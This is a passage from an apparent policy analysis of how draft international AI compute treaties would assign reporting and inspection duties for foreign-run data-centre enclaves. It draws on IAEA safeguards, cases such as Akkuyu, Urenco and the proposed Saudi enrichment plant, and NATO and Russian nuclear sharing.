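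Under the web draft, the treaty's agency has 30 days to respond, and its silence counts as approval unless it asks for more time. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. This is a large change for an enclave, because G or O could file the web draft's report from its own capital, but under the later version no reportable run could start until H had issued visas and the operator had shown the inspectors its code.

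Both drafts also require a party that discovers a run above the limit to report it and halt it. This clause doesn't mention territory or jurisdiction. Read literally, it would require H to stop an illegal run in the hub as soon as its officials learned of it, which H could do by cutting the power. G and O would have the same duty if they found out, but might need H's help to carry it out.

In their rules on research, Scher and colleagues do consider a case that spans three countries. Both drafts forbid parties to assist banned AI research, for example by funding it, hosting it or providing chips for it. In the commentary's example, a company in one jurisdiction hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. The list of forbidden acts is long so that each state is clearly responsible for preventing its own part.

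If the company in the hypothetical hub did banned research, this approach would make H answerable for the hosting and O for any funding it provided or allowed. Whether G would be answerable is less clear, because supplying the law that governs a data centre is not obviously on the list. A separate clause would still require G to prevent banned research by entities within its jurisdiction. As with chemical weapons, shared responsibility suits a ban but does not determine which state should keep the register.

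### Who lets inspectors in

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site where somebody suspects a violation. Under both drafts, H must grant access within 24 hours of the call for inspection because the site is on its soil, whichever state declared the hub. If H has promised G that nobody will enter without G's consent, it may have to break one agreement to keep the other.

Even prompt access could come too late, since the hub could pass the training limit in under three hours. The drafts therefore rely more on permanent monitoring at declared clusters, through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing. The clause is worded "Parties accept" this monitoring, and doesn't specify which party must accept it for a given cluster.

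The rules on challenge inspections raise two more problems for an enclave. Both the party that requested the inspection and the party under inspection must approve the inspection team. If inspectors suspect O's company in G's hub on H's land, all three states could claim the right to reject a team member. The limit of 20 inspections a year clearly applies to H. If H hosted ten foreign hubs, two inspections of each would leave none for its own data centres, unless the council raised the limit.

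Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They quote its clause letting a party request an inspection in another party's territory or "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that other party, but their own clause omits the quoted phrase. Adding it would let a party direct its request to G as well as H, though G would still need H's cooperation to get the inspectors to the site.

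The two drafts differ more on who decides. In the web draft, a majority of a 15-member council can approve a challenge inspection. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree, so either could block an inspection of a hub run by one of its own companies. The web draft gives monitoring to an international agency, while the later draft has the parties do it themselves, with a technical body to coordinate them. A host or guest that would accept a neutral agency's staff might be less willing to admit American or Chinese officials.

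Scher and colleagues leave some room for negotiation over sensitive sites, which could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Data embassies would be obvious candidates. The methods that Scher and colleagues add include chips that the council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance, which a guest could find harder to accept. Washington and Beijing would then have the power to stop the machines, which is half of control as the previous section defined it.

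Earlier research on verification also assumed that a single government could grant inspectors access. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation they need and lists data-centre inspections among those that require approval from the nation under suspicion. In an extended hub, the suspected state might be G or O, while physical access depends on H.

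An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, contains less detail. It would ban AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP and regulate those above $10^{21}$. It counts 32-bit operations, so its figures are not directly comparable with MIRI's. Each party would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the clause leaves unclear whether this means hardware that the state owns, governs or has on its soil, so no state would clearly have to declare hardware in the zone. The parties would promise only to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to investigate "within their borders", so access would again depend on H.

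### If one of the three states stays outside the treaty

The Miotti draft would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, so at first most hubs would probably involve at least one state that had not joined. Under MIRI's drafts, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and there is a presumption against selling or transferring chips to non-parties.

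If G stayed outside the agreement while H joined, G could not own and run a private hub on H's territory, but it could still rent one. Scher and colleagues note that their export rule would let non-parties use chips in member states over the internet, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. They add that a stricter treaty could ban such rentals. By renting, G could keep much of the computing power but would lose legal title to the machines, and possibly the immunities that came with running the hub.

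Verification would be harder in the opposite case, where G joined and H did not. G might have to declare the hub, but H would have no duty to admit inspectors. The export rule might prevent this by stopping chips from reaching H. But the rule applies to transfers "to non-Party States or entities outside a Party State", and G could argue that chips it sent to its own private hub had never left a party's possession.

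Withdrawal produces a similar mismatch. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove all covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. If H left, it would have to remove or disable G's hub too, even though G had complied with the agreement. If G left, the clause would not cover its chips in H, and the other parties would have to rely on the rule that only members may own or operate them.

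Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, the idea of using foreign hosting to deter states from quitting the treaty. States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The deterrent works only if the host may seize the machines, which a data embassy's immunities are meant to prevent.

### Judging the state that imports the chips

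In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) focuses instead on the supply of chips. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the rule in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts exports of nuclear material to states without safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it complied with the standards of a new International AI Agency. The proposal is an outline rather than treaty text, but its main test is whether the state importing the chips complies, and for the hypothetical hub that state is H.

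Belfield's test assesses the importing state's regulation, but in an enclave a different state's regulation may apply. Suppose H regulates AI strictly and G barely at all. Exporters would approve a shipment to H, but G's weak rules would govern how the chips were used in the enclave. If G were strict and H lax, exporters would refuse to ship chips that might have been well supervised.

Belfield worries about "compute havens", states that would attract AI developers with weak oversight as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. An enclave could create one inside a well-regulated country. He also names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that did not yet have an effective regime for frontier AI and might resent limits on their access. Under his proposed agreement, either could argue that it should receive chips because they would be housed in a hub governed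 by the law of a compliant guest state. The members would need a rule for deciding whether that was enough.

Belfield's proposed agency would handle a hub better than his export rule does, because it would monitor firms and facilities. He contrasts it with an earlier proposal for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Inspectors could check a particular data hall's security and training runs without first settling whose jurisdiction it is in. They would still need someone's permission to enter, and Belfield treats on-site inspection as a distant goal, to follow years of lighter monitoring.

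His agreement would also track individual chips in a registry, each with a unique identifier. The registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its latest recorded holder would be responsible. In an extended hub that would usually be the operator, so nobody would have to choose between H, G and O. But the rule makes a company responsible rather than a state, and it covers only diversion, so it would not help if the operator used the chips for a prohibited training run without moving them.

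Belfield suggests two hardware features relevant to this gap, though chipmakers would have to develop them further. The first estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. This could show that a chip was in H, but not whether it was in a row under G's law or in the ordinary row next to it. The second, multiparty control, prevents a large training run from starting until every holder of a cryptographic key approves it. Belfield presents it as a way to discourage diversion. In an enclave, H and G could each hold a key, so either could refuse a run without sending anyone into the data hall.

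## How nuclear safeguards treat foreign-operated facilities

Governments have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s, because a company from one country may own a reactor or uranium plant in another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites and keeps accounts of the material in them. These safeguards are meant to show that nobody is diverting the material to weapons. In practice, the IAEA assigns the uranium in a foreign-run plant to the state where the plant stands.

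### Three grounds in one clause

Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It covers activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction "or carried out under its control anywhere". (Articles I and II, which concern the weapons themselves, raise a separate question about control.)

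Each state then concludes its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a model known as INFCIRC/153, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The model's first paragraph repeats the three grounds. Any one of them is enough to require a state to accept safeguards, just as either jurisdiction or control is enough under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a Dutch government agency ran a reactor in Turkey, the fuel would be on Turkish territory and arguably under Dutch control, so both states could have to accept safeguards on it.

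Later paragraphs of the model agreement make double counting unlikely. Under paragraph 41, the IAEA sets up one inventory of all safeguarded material "in the State", "irrespective of its origin". Other paragraphs cover transfers "into the State" and "out of the State". None of these provisions depends on who owns the material or runs the plant. These accounting rules make little sense unless location decides which state accounts for the material, though this is not explicit in the model agreement.

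The legal basis for responsibility matters because Article III does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. If responsibility followed control, the fuel in a Russian-run reactor in Turkey could count as Russia's, and Turkey could argue that it owed no inspections there. A compute treaty would create a similar loophole if it set a higher cap for some parties or some states stayed outside it. Hosts and operators would then have a reason to assign chips to whichever guest state had the loosest obligations.

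### How a state keeps its account

The state must run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. Plant operators measure what they have, the state collects their records and reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA checks the results, partly with its own measurements. In deciding how often to inspect, the IAEA considers whether the operators are independent of the state's accounting system. A private hub would do badly on this criterion if the guest state kept the accounts, because the guest state would also be the operator.

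Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state must send design information to the IAEA. This includes the plant's location, purpose, capacity and layout, the route the material takes through it, and who is responsible for the material accounts. Inspectors can visit the plant to check this information. If the state considers part of the design especially sensitive, it can have the IAEA study the documents on the state's own premises instead of sending copies to the agency.

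The IAEA then uses the design information to divide the plant into material balance areas. In each area, it must be possible to measure everything that enters or leaves and to take stock of what is inside. The basic calculation for an accounting period is

$$\text{MUF} = (B + I - D) - E$$

where $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $I$ the increases, $D$ the decreases and $E$ the stock that the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A positive figure can mean theft, but it can also mean a measurement error or uranium stuck in the pipes, so the IAEA must state the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

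A state can also ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without studying the process. In the same way, a hub that occupies a few fenced-off rows in a Saudi data hall could form its own accounting area with a separate inventory, which would avoid the mixed cluster that MIRI's drafts would create.

The state can also refuse individual inspectors, but the operator cannot. The IAEA's director general proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member governing body. Once the state accepts an inspector, it must issue any necessary visa as quickly as possible. Its officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Inspectors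 may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they depend on the operator for help.

Routine inspections usually require a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, though the IAEA can carry out some unannounced. Inspectors can go only to agreed "strategic points", and the normal limit for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek wider access through a special inspection, but the state must agree. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand urgent action.

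The state where the plant is located has all these duties. It reports the material, describes the plant, accepts the inspectors and issues their visas. This is the best argument for assigning responsibility by territory in a compute treaty too, because the state that declares a hub would also control physical access to it.

The model also allows nuclear material to be counted without being inspected in one unusual case. A state may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. While the material is outside safeguards, the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. A compute treaty could similarly exempt some data embassies from routine entry while still counting their chips toward a state's total.

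### When responsibility passes to the importer

Paragraph 91 governs shipments between states. The exporting state is responsible for the material until the importing state takes over, which it must do by the time the material reaches its destination. The two governments choose the handover point, such as the port of departure or the gate of the power station. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory or travels under its flag.

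The next few paragraphs let the IAEA track this handover. The exporter must normally give notice at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping, and must say where and roughly when responsibility will pass. The importer sends a matching notice. Inspectors may seal the cargo before departure and check it when the importer unpacks it, but they may not delay the shipment. Safeguards under the exporter's agreement end only once the importing state has assumed responsibility. If the material will not be under safeguards in the importing state, the exporter must arrange for that state to confirm to the IAEA within three months that the transfer took place.

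These notices apply to shipments above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is

$$m \times e^2$$

where $m$ is the weight in kilograms and $e$ is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One effective kilogram is therefore 400 kilograms of uranium at 5 per cent, or only 25 kilograms at 20 per cent. The H100-equivalent does a similar job for chips.

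Paragraph 91 would work well for a shipment of chips to the hypothetical extended hub. The exporting state would count the chips until H, the host, took them over, and H would count them from then on. The paragraph is harder to apply to a private hub, because G, the guest state, might ship its own chips to a site run by its own officials and could claim that no other state had received them. Nuclear practice suggests that H should still add the chips to its account on arrival, but a compute treaty would have to include that rule explicitly.

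Paragraph 91, like the transfer notice in MIRI's drafts, would not cover a change in governing law without a shipment. This gap would not matter under a territorial rule, since the chips would stay in H's account. If the treaty assigned chips by governing law, it would need an equivalent notice in which both governments stated the date responsibility passed.

### Akkuyu, Urenco and Bushehr

The Akkuyu nuclear power station in Turkey is the closest existing parallel to an extended hub. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, builds, owns and operates it under a 2010 agreement between the two governments. For safeguards, Turkey has the duty to report the fuel and admit the inspectors because the reactors are in Turkey, whatever the nationality of the project company. That company is a Rosatom subsidiary incorporated in Turkey, so the *Barcelona Traction* test would make it Turkish and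 a test based on the ultimate parent would make it Russian.

The work is divided differently at Bushehr, in southern Iran. Russia finished the reactor and supplies its fuel, but Iran owns the plant and an Iranian company operates it with Russian help. The *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 1974, makes Iran responsible for reporting to the agency and admitting its inspectors. Russian specialists at the plant could not let in an inspector whom Iran had refused.

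Under the transfer rule, responsibility for Bushehr's fuel passes to Iran with each delivery. Russia agreed to take back the spent fuel, so responsibility would pass back to Russia with each return. Both governments can identify the fuel, route and date of each transfer.

Urenco enriches uranium at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. The British and Dutch states and two German utilities own the company. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together in the Treaty of Almelo (1970). The three governments supervise the technology jointly, but they do not keep a joint account of the uranium based on ownership of the company.

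Reports for the Dutch and German plants go through Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. The preamble of its safeguards agreement, as reproduced by Law Insider, describes an arrangement between Euratom, its member states and the IAEA that preserves the rights and obligations of both Euratom and the states. Euratom has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's.

Britain left Euratom after Brexit and now reports for Capenhurst itself. Because Britain and the United States are nuclear-weapon states, they accept safeguards voluntarily. Each country offers the IAEA a list of civil plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Uranium at Eunice, in New Mexico, therefore comes under the American arrangement, even though the owners are European. Germany and the Netherlands do not report that uranium as their own, though they might owe mandatory safeguards on it if control by the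 owners' governments decided the matter.

The table compares these plants with the possible American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, discussed below.

| Plant | Owner | Operator | State or body that reports | Who admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkuyu, Turkey | Rosatom, through a Turkish-registered company | The same company | Turkey | Turkey |
| Bushehr, Iran | Iran | An Iranian company with Russian help | Iran | Iran |
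| Almelo and Gronau | Urenco | Urenco | Euratom | The Netherlands or Germany, with Euratom |
| Capenhurst, England | Urenco | Urenco | Britain | Britain, if the IAEA selects the plant |
| Eunice, New Mexico | Urenco | Urenco's US subsidiary | United States | United States, if the IAEA selects the plant |
| Possible US-run plant in Saudi Arabia | Probably a US company | A US company | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |

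Foreign ownership does not bring foreign law with it at any of the existing plants. Turkey licenses Akkuyu, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses Eunice. If Rosatom's subsidiary refused to hand over its fuel records, Turkey could demand them under its own law. In this respect Akkuyu is more like the American-owned data centres planned for Qatar than like an extended hub, where the guest's law might govern the operator's records.

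The nuclear precedent therefore supports a territorial rule only if the host can get an inventory from the operator. A compute treaty could require every host to reserve that power in its hub agreements, even if it gave up other powers. The inventory would not have to include the guest's data or describe what the machines were running.

H and G could also follow Euratom's model and create a joint body to collect the operator's records and report them to the verification body. The chips would still count toward H's total. Such an arrangement need not have as many members as the EU. Argentina and Brazil already had a bilateral accounting regime alongside their IAEA agreements when they concluded nuclear deals with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which campaigns for stronger non-proliferation rules.

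### An American-run plant on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia may host a nuclear plant that is much more like an enclave. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that US companies could build a "black box" enrichment plant there, which News Arena India explains as a site that Americans would own and operate without direct Saudi input. The aim would be to supply the kingdom with reactor fuel but not the technology, because the centrifuges that make fuel can also make material for bombs.

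Wright and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. It is known as a "123 agreement" after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one. It permits cooperation on enrichment but, according to a source in Reuters' *Trump to seek Congress approval for Saudi Arabia nuclear energy pact*, does not oblige the United States to transfer the technology. The two governments must first carry out a two-year study, which could lead to enrichment of up to 5 per cent. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) reports that a second study would consider fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent.

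*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes a plant that the United States would build and operate as one option if the study supports enrichment. Davenport doubts that Washington could stop information from leaking to Saudi officials or protect the site in a war. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. FDD, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to block the deal, found no black-box terms in the agreement itself, though two side letters remain classified. It expects the governments to negotiate such terms separately, if at all.

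Saudi Arabia would do the reporting regardless of who ran the plant. It already has a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which it negotiated in 2024. An additional US–Saudi safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, would require Saudi Arabia to list every "covered site" and describe the use, contents and activities of each building there. It would also have to report nuclear imports from the United States, exports of covered material and a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. The first reports would be due within 180 days, with yearly updates, according to the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text.

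The kingdom would also have to admit inspectors to the covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on site. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the arrangement before any joint nuclear activity begins.

If the black box worked as intended, Saudi officials would have to describe a building whose most important room they could not enter. They would depend on the American operator for the description, just as the host of an extended hub would depend on the operator for a list of chips. The IAEA's model has ways to protect sensitive designs from inspectors, including the special balance area, but none for a design that a foreign operator keeps from the reporting state. The United States and Saudi Arabia would therefore have to agree on their own arrangement.

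According to FDD, Saudi Arabia would need American consent to transfer the material to another country, reprocess spent fuel or alter sensitive material. This would give the United States considerable power over the material, as export licences do over chips, but the uranium would still not be counted in the United States' safeguards accounts.

The main dispute over the deal is about undeclared sites. Critics wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states and Euratom have ratified such a protocol. AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) quotes Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who called it "revolutionary" that Washington would consider transferring such sensitive technology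 without the usual level of oversight. The Trump administration considers the bilateral arrangement an adequate substitute. The arrangement adds faster inspections and more detailed reports, but only for sites of US–Saudi cooperation, so these measures would not help inspectors find a secret Saudi plant elsewhere.

A compute treaty could make the same mistake if it let inspectors visit only the hubs that H and G had declared. Inspectors might verify every chip in those hubs and still miss an undeclared data centre a few kilometres away.

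On 3 December 2026, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would come into force later that month. President Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although its text contains no such condition. Even if cooperation goes ahead, an American-run enrichment plant is still years away because of the two-year study.

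### Where the comparison with uranium fails

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a machine that processes something else. Standard safeguards count the uranium in an enrichment plant rather than the centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, inspections under a standard agreement apply only where nuclear material is present, and inspectors need the Additional Protocol to get access to the factories where centrifuges are made.

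The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is therefore a better precedent for a cap on computing capacity. It allowed Iran to operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. But Iran owned the centrifuges and ran them on its own territory, so the negotiators did not have to decide which state they belonged to.

Counting chips should be easier than accounting for uranium in some ways. Uranium can be a gas in a pipe or a powder in a drum, and every measurement has some error. Chips are separate objects, often with serial numbers, and are shipped across borders in boxes. The safeguards rules on inventories and transfers could therefore apply to a cap on compute capacity with fairly modest changes.

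A cap on training runs is much harder to fit into this system. Inspectors can account for uranium because a kilogram that leaves one area must be somewhere else. A floating-point operation is over as soon as the chip performs it, so inspectors cannot measure it a month later. The operation leaves behind heat, an entry on an electricity bill, and perhaps a log and a tiny contribution to a trained model.

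Inspectors could try to reconstruct the hub's computation from records. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, the hypothetical hub would perform about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a year. A 1 per cent error would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough for twelve runs at the limit in MIRI's drafts. An operator who reported 38 per cent instead of 40 would hide five times as much. Annual accounts would therefore be of little use unless inspectors could also check individual jobs.

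A week's notice of an inspection may be acceptable at a power reactor, because the fuel will still be there to count, but a forbidden AI training run could be over long before inspectors arrived.

Chips can also be used from another state without being shipped there. Suppose a researcher in O, the operator's home state, starts a training run on the chips in H. O receives no shipment, so paragraph 91 provides no point at which responsibility could pass from H to O. The simplest solution is to leave responsibility for the computation with H, even if its officials knew nothing about the job.

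Electricity companies can buy uranium enrichment as a service, much as they might buy cloud computing. A company sends uranium to a Urenco plant, pays for enrichment and gets the product back. The customer may own the uranium throughout, but the plant's location determines where the uranium appears in the safeguards accounts. When the enriched uranium leaves for another country, the sending country's inventory falls and the receiving country's rises. A trained model, by contrast, can be sent abroad from the hub as a file while a copy remains in H. A treaty could require the operator to give notice of the transfer, but if the operator failed to do so, there would be no missing stock to alert inspectors.

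## Nuclear sharing and the test of control

Under nuclear safeguards, the state where a reactor stands must account for its fuel, even if a foreign operator runs the reactor. For weapons, Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead depend on who controls them. Since the 1960s, the United States and its allies have taken this to mean that Germany can host American bombs and remain a non-nuclear-weapon state. Other governments still dispute that reading.

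### American bombs at European bases

The United States has shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies in some form since 1954, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists six bases in five countries where the United States has long stored them: Kleine Brogel in Belgium, Büchel in Germany, Aviano and Ghedi in Italy, Volkel in the Netherlands and Incirlik in Turkey. The current weapon is the B61-12, a guided gravity bomb.

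*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 100 bombs for February 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 100 to 120 for January. The estimates aren't independent, since the same researchers lead both. The upper figure allows for bombs at RAF Lakenheath in England, where the evidence is unclear. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry the bombs and to join the sharing arrangement in the 2030s.

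In peacetime, US Air Force personnel guard the bombs in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, and a lock stops anyone without the code from arming one. In a war, the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France, would approve a mission and the American president would authorise it. The Americans would then release a bomb to a Belgian, German, Italian or Dutch crew, who train for this in peacetime. (Turkish aircraft have only a contingency role.) The crew would fly the bomb to the target in their own country's aircraft, with no American on board.

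Kristensen and colleagues use two grounds of attribution. They count the bombs as part of the American arsenal, but they also list Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe. They list Turkey only as a host.

### The American argument

In the early 1960s, the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union objected, mainly because West Germany would have had a share in it. According to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, the United States decided to drop such schemes in April 1966. The allies received a role in nuclear planning instead, and American and Soviet negotiators drafted Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that September.

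Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly" to any recipient. Article II forbids a state without nuclear weapons to receive either. The allies asked Washington whether the existing deployments could continue, and Alberque reprints the answers in their final form of 28 April 1967. They amount to an argument in five steps:

1. The treaty deals only with what it prohibits, so whatever it doesn't mention remains lawful.
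2. It prohibits the transfer of bombs and warheads, or of control over them. Aircraft and missiles that carry them are outside it.
3. The United States can station bombs that it owns and controls on an ally's territory without transferring anything.
4. Allies can consult and plan together for nuclear war, because this transfers nothing either.
5. The allies might receive the bombs after a decision to go to war, but by then the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

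The US Department of State's *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967), an oral note of 22 February, already contained the first step. That step resembles the *Lotus* ruling's principle that states may do what international law does not prohibit. The second step follows from the treaty's wording, which mentions weapons but not their delivery systems.

The third step supports the whole peacetime arrangement, and its weakness is that nobody defined control. The allies' question described the bombs as "owned and controlled by the United States", so the answer assumed what a critic would dispute. The argument for American control is that Americans hold the bombs, the codes and the authority to release them. Germany could keep its aircraft on the ground but could not use a bomb without American help, and on this view the power to refuse doesn't amount to control.

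The fifth step is necessary because NATO's plan ends with an allied crew in possession of a bomb. The British government gave the House of Commons the same reading on 8 July 1968, saying that the treaty "would not be operative" once the allies decided on war (Hansard, 1968). The American answers went into the Congressional record the next day, during hearings on ratification.

### Objections from non-aligned states, Russia and China

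The treaty has no wartime exception. Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but the party must give three months' notice. If the rule against transfers lapsed as soon as governments chose war, it would lapse when a transfer was most likely. It is also unclear whose decision to go to war would count, and whether a small war would be enough. Critics cite the final declaration of the treaty's 1985 review conference, in which the parties spoke of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances".

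The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly called on nuclear-weapon states to stop nuclear sharing for military purposes under any kind of security arrangement. Some critics add that the peacetime preparations already transfer control "indirectly", because certified aircraft and trained crews leave only the last step for wartime. The United States replies that being able to use a bomb after somebody hands it over is different from controlling it. This is right in peacetime, but it makes the arrangement depend heavily on the handover being lawful in wartime.

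Russia has called the arrangements a violation since 2014, but the Soviet Union knew about them when it agreed to the treaty. Alberque records that American diplomats showed the answers to their Soviet counterparts in Geneva on 28 April 1967, four months before the two governments submitted a joint draft. An American briefing paper of March 1967 in the National Security Archive claims that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to approve of NATO's arrangements in public. That paper gives only the American account, but the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a history from a Russian institute, also describes a compromise that treated NATO's sharing as compatible with both articles.

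China has made similar accusations. The Pacific Forum (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, published a reply arguing that a Chinese report ignored Alberque's archival evidence and repeated claims from a European anti-nuclear group's 2000 paper. The archives support the reply on what Washington and Moscow had agreed, but they are weaker evidence of what other states accepted. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eight days before the answers entered the Congressional record, so states that signed on the first day may not have seen them. Most ratified later, when they could have read the answers and objected.

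The historical evidence shows that the two superpowers accepted foreign bombs on allied soil under American control. It is much less certain whether the other parties ever agreed that the treaty would stop applying in wartime.

### Russian weapons in Belarus

In March 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. He defended the plan with the American argument, saying that Russia would keep control of the weapons and that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades. The Nautilus Institute notes that neither Russia nor Belarus has published a lengthy legal defence.

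Russia supplied Belarus with Iskander short-range missile launchers and helped prepare its Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Belarusian forces would deliver Russian warheads, much as German pilots would deliver American bombs. Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko later said the deliveries were complete. Kristensen and colleagues were still unsure in December 2025 whether any warheads were in the country. Satellite images of a depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, show new security fences, an antenna and a rail station, all consistent with nuclear storage. The researchers assume that Russia would control any warheads there, but they cannot confirm this from images.

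Estimates of the Russian arsenal don't help either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put Russia's non-strategic warheads (those for shorter-range weapons) at nearly 1,800 in March 2026 and stressed that this estimate is uncertain. A few dozen could move to Belarus without visibly changing that total.

At the end of 2025, Russia added the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, to its weapons in Belarus. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis and two colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site. On 30 December, Russia's defence ministry released a video of the launchers in Belarusian forests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw*. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence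 chief said that units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). His government is at war with Russia, but his claim is consistent with the Russian video.

If Russian units operate the Oreshnik, Russia has the warhead, the launcher and the crew, and Belarus provides the land, so Russian control is clearer than with the Iskander. Yet Lukashenko has spoken as though he could use the missile himself. When he asked Putin for it in December 2024, he did so on the condition that Belarus's leaders would choose the targets. Večernji list's *Lukašenko zaprijetio Orešnikom* reports that in February 2026 he warned that Belarus might use the Oreshnik if Ukraine or NATO attacked sites on its territory. He may have been bluffing to deter an attack. Outsiders can't tell, because neither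 government publishes the command procedures that would show whether he could use it.

In May 2026, the Russian and Belarusian armies practised mock deliveries of nuclear warheads to Belarusian missile units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). Putin described it as their first joint training in managing strategic and tactical nuclear forces. Some analysts had regarded the Belarus deployment as mainly political, with little military use. The exercise rehearsed the step at which a Belarusian unit would receive a warhead, though it doesn't prove that real warheads are in Belarus.

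### The prohibition treaty's answer

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, prohibits each party from allowing any stationing of nuclear weapons "in its territory or at any place under its jurisdiction or control" (text reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross). This ban depends on where the weapons are, regardless of who owns them or holds the codes.

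A state that already hosts another state's nuclear weapons can still join the treaty. It must declare to the UN Secretary-General whether such weapons are on its territory within 30 days of the treaty entering into force for that state. Article 4(4) then requires it to ensure the prompt removal of any nuclear weapons that another state owns, possesses or controls (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to remove foreign nuclear weapons* explains that the parties set a 90-day deadline for removal in 2022, and that the host must afterwards declare that it has complied.

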